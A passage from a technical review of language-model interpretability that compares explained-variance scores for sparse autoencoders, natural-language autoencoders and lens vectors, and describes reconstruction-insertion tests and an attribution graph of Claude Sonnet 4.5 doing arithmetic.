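where $R_k(x)$ is the probability that the activation belongs to region $k$ and $z_k$ is its position along that region's directions. The same change can therefore have a different description in a region about films than in one about emotions. The largest versions have about 32,000 regions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. This extends Heimersheim's clustering, which used only the centers. Shafran and colleagues focus on how well the regions locate and steer concepts, where they outperformed SAEs in most settings, so their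 main results don't provide a share to compare with the others.

### Which scores can be compared?

| Method | Model and depth | Description of each activation | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | Claude Sonnet 4.5, workspace layers | About 25 tokens | Excess over random directions | At most 10% |
| Oracle lens | Claude Haiku 4.5, about two thirds | Ten four-token phrases | Whitened | 31% |
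| SAE, fitted trend | GPT-4, residual stream | A fixed number of features | Centered | 76% at $C=10^{-5}$, limit of 91% |
| NLA | Three Claude models, two thirds | Up to about 500 tokens | Centered, equal lengths | 60–80% |
| NLA | Gemma-3-27B, middle to late | Up to about 500 tokens | Centered, equal lengths | 71% |

The NLA scores use the same formula, but the NLAs had different amounts of training, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easier to describe. The SAE and NLA scores both subtract the mean, but only the NLA scores remove differences in length. The models and the form of the descriptions also differ. Ranking the oracle lens's 31% against any of the other scores would require repeating the measurement on unwhitened activations.

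The figure for lens vectors is low partly because the measure excludes what chance would explain and doesn't subtract the mean. Neither difference is likely to account for the whole gap with NLAs. The earlier estimate for lens vectors was below 20% even with chance included, and lens vectors explain no more of concept vectors, which already have a baseline subtracted.

### Putting the reconstruction back

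Researchers can also put a reconstruction back into the network and measure how much the prediction loss rises, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for their "loss recovered" scores. This can reveal damage that explained variance doesn't show. In the earlier example, one direction had 1% of the variance but almost all of the effect on the output. A reconstruction that left out only that direction would explain 99% of the variance and lose almost all of that effect.

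SAE errors in real models can also harm predictions more than their size suggests. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that inserting SAE reconstructions raised the prediction loss more than random changes of the same size did. Explained variance alone would not have revealed this difference, because it is about the same for errors of equal size.

Later work by Heimersheim and others disputed that this makes SAE errors abnormal. A random change mostly moves an activation in directions that ordinary text rarely does, and the network may barely respond to them. When SAE errors were instead compared with changes along the difference between two real activations, the extra damage disappeared. SAE errors therefore seem about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, while random noise seems unusually harmless.

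Engels and colleagues used the same test to check whether the nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE's reconstruction. Each reduced the extra prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the part that wider SAEs fail to capture also contributes to the model's predictions.

An NLA's reconstruction can fail this kind of test too. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the new text, and replaced the original activation with it at the end of the first line, but the rhyme didn't change. Adding the difference between the edited and original reconstructions instead, at sufficient strength, worked about half the time. In Haiku 3.5, full replacement consistently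 produced "mouse" when the NLA was at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. The choice of layer may therefore explain the failure in Opus 4.6, but the plan could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction could be too inaccurate.

### An attribution graph with a large remainder

Researchers can also keep the unexplained part and trace how much of the output depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues did this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of a network's activations influence one another and the answer. They split the activation at each layer and token into a few lens vectors and a remainder. Each lens vector became a node labeled with its word, and the remainder became an unlabeled node. Holding attention patterns fixed, they used derivatives to estimate how strongly each node influenced the nodes in the next layer.

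Most of the influence on the output went through the remainder nodes. The graphs were much less complete than similar ones based on trained dictionaries, but the lens vectors came with labels and didn't require training a dictionary.

The labeled part still included useful steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the graph had nodes for 21, 42 and 49, in the order the model needed them. A node for "doubled" also led to 42, which suggested that the model had combined "times" and "2" into one operation. To test this, the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled", and the model answered 70, which is 3 × 21 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the top answer became 133, and when they replaced 42 with 63, it became 70, as expected from the remaining steps (63 × 2 + 7 and 63 + 7).

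The model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space. The number 4 had no visible connection to the 21 node, and swapping the lens vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The 2 never appeared as a node and contributed only through the remainder.

This is compatible with the swap experiments, in which the J-space component of an intermediate's vector had more effect than its remainder, because the two remainders are different. In the swap experiments, the remainder is the rest of one concept's vector, with everything unrelated to that concept already subtracted. In the graph, it is the rest of the whole activation, including the numbers in the question, the grammar and any calculation that no lens vector represents. The J-space component can therefore be the most influential part of the model's representation of 21 even though most of the influence on the answer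 comes from elsewhere in the activation.
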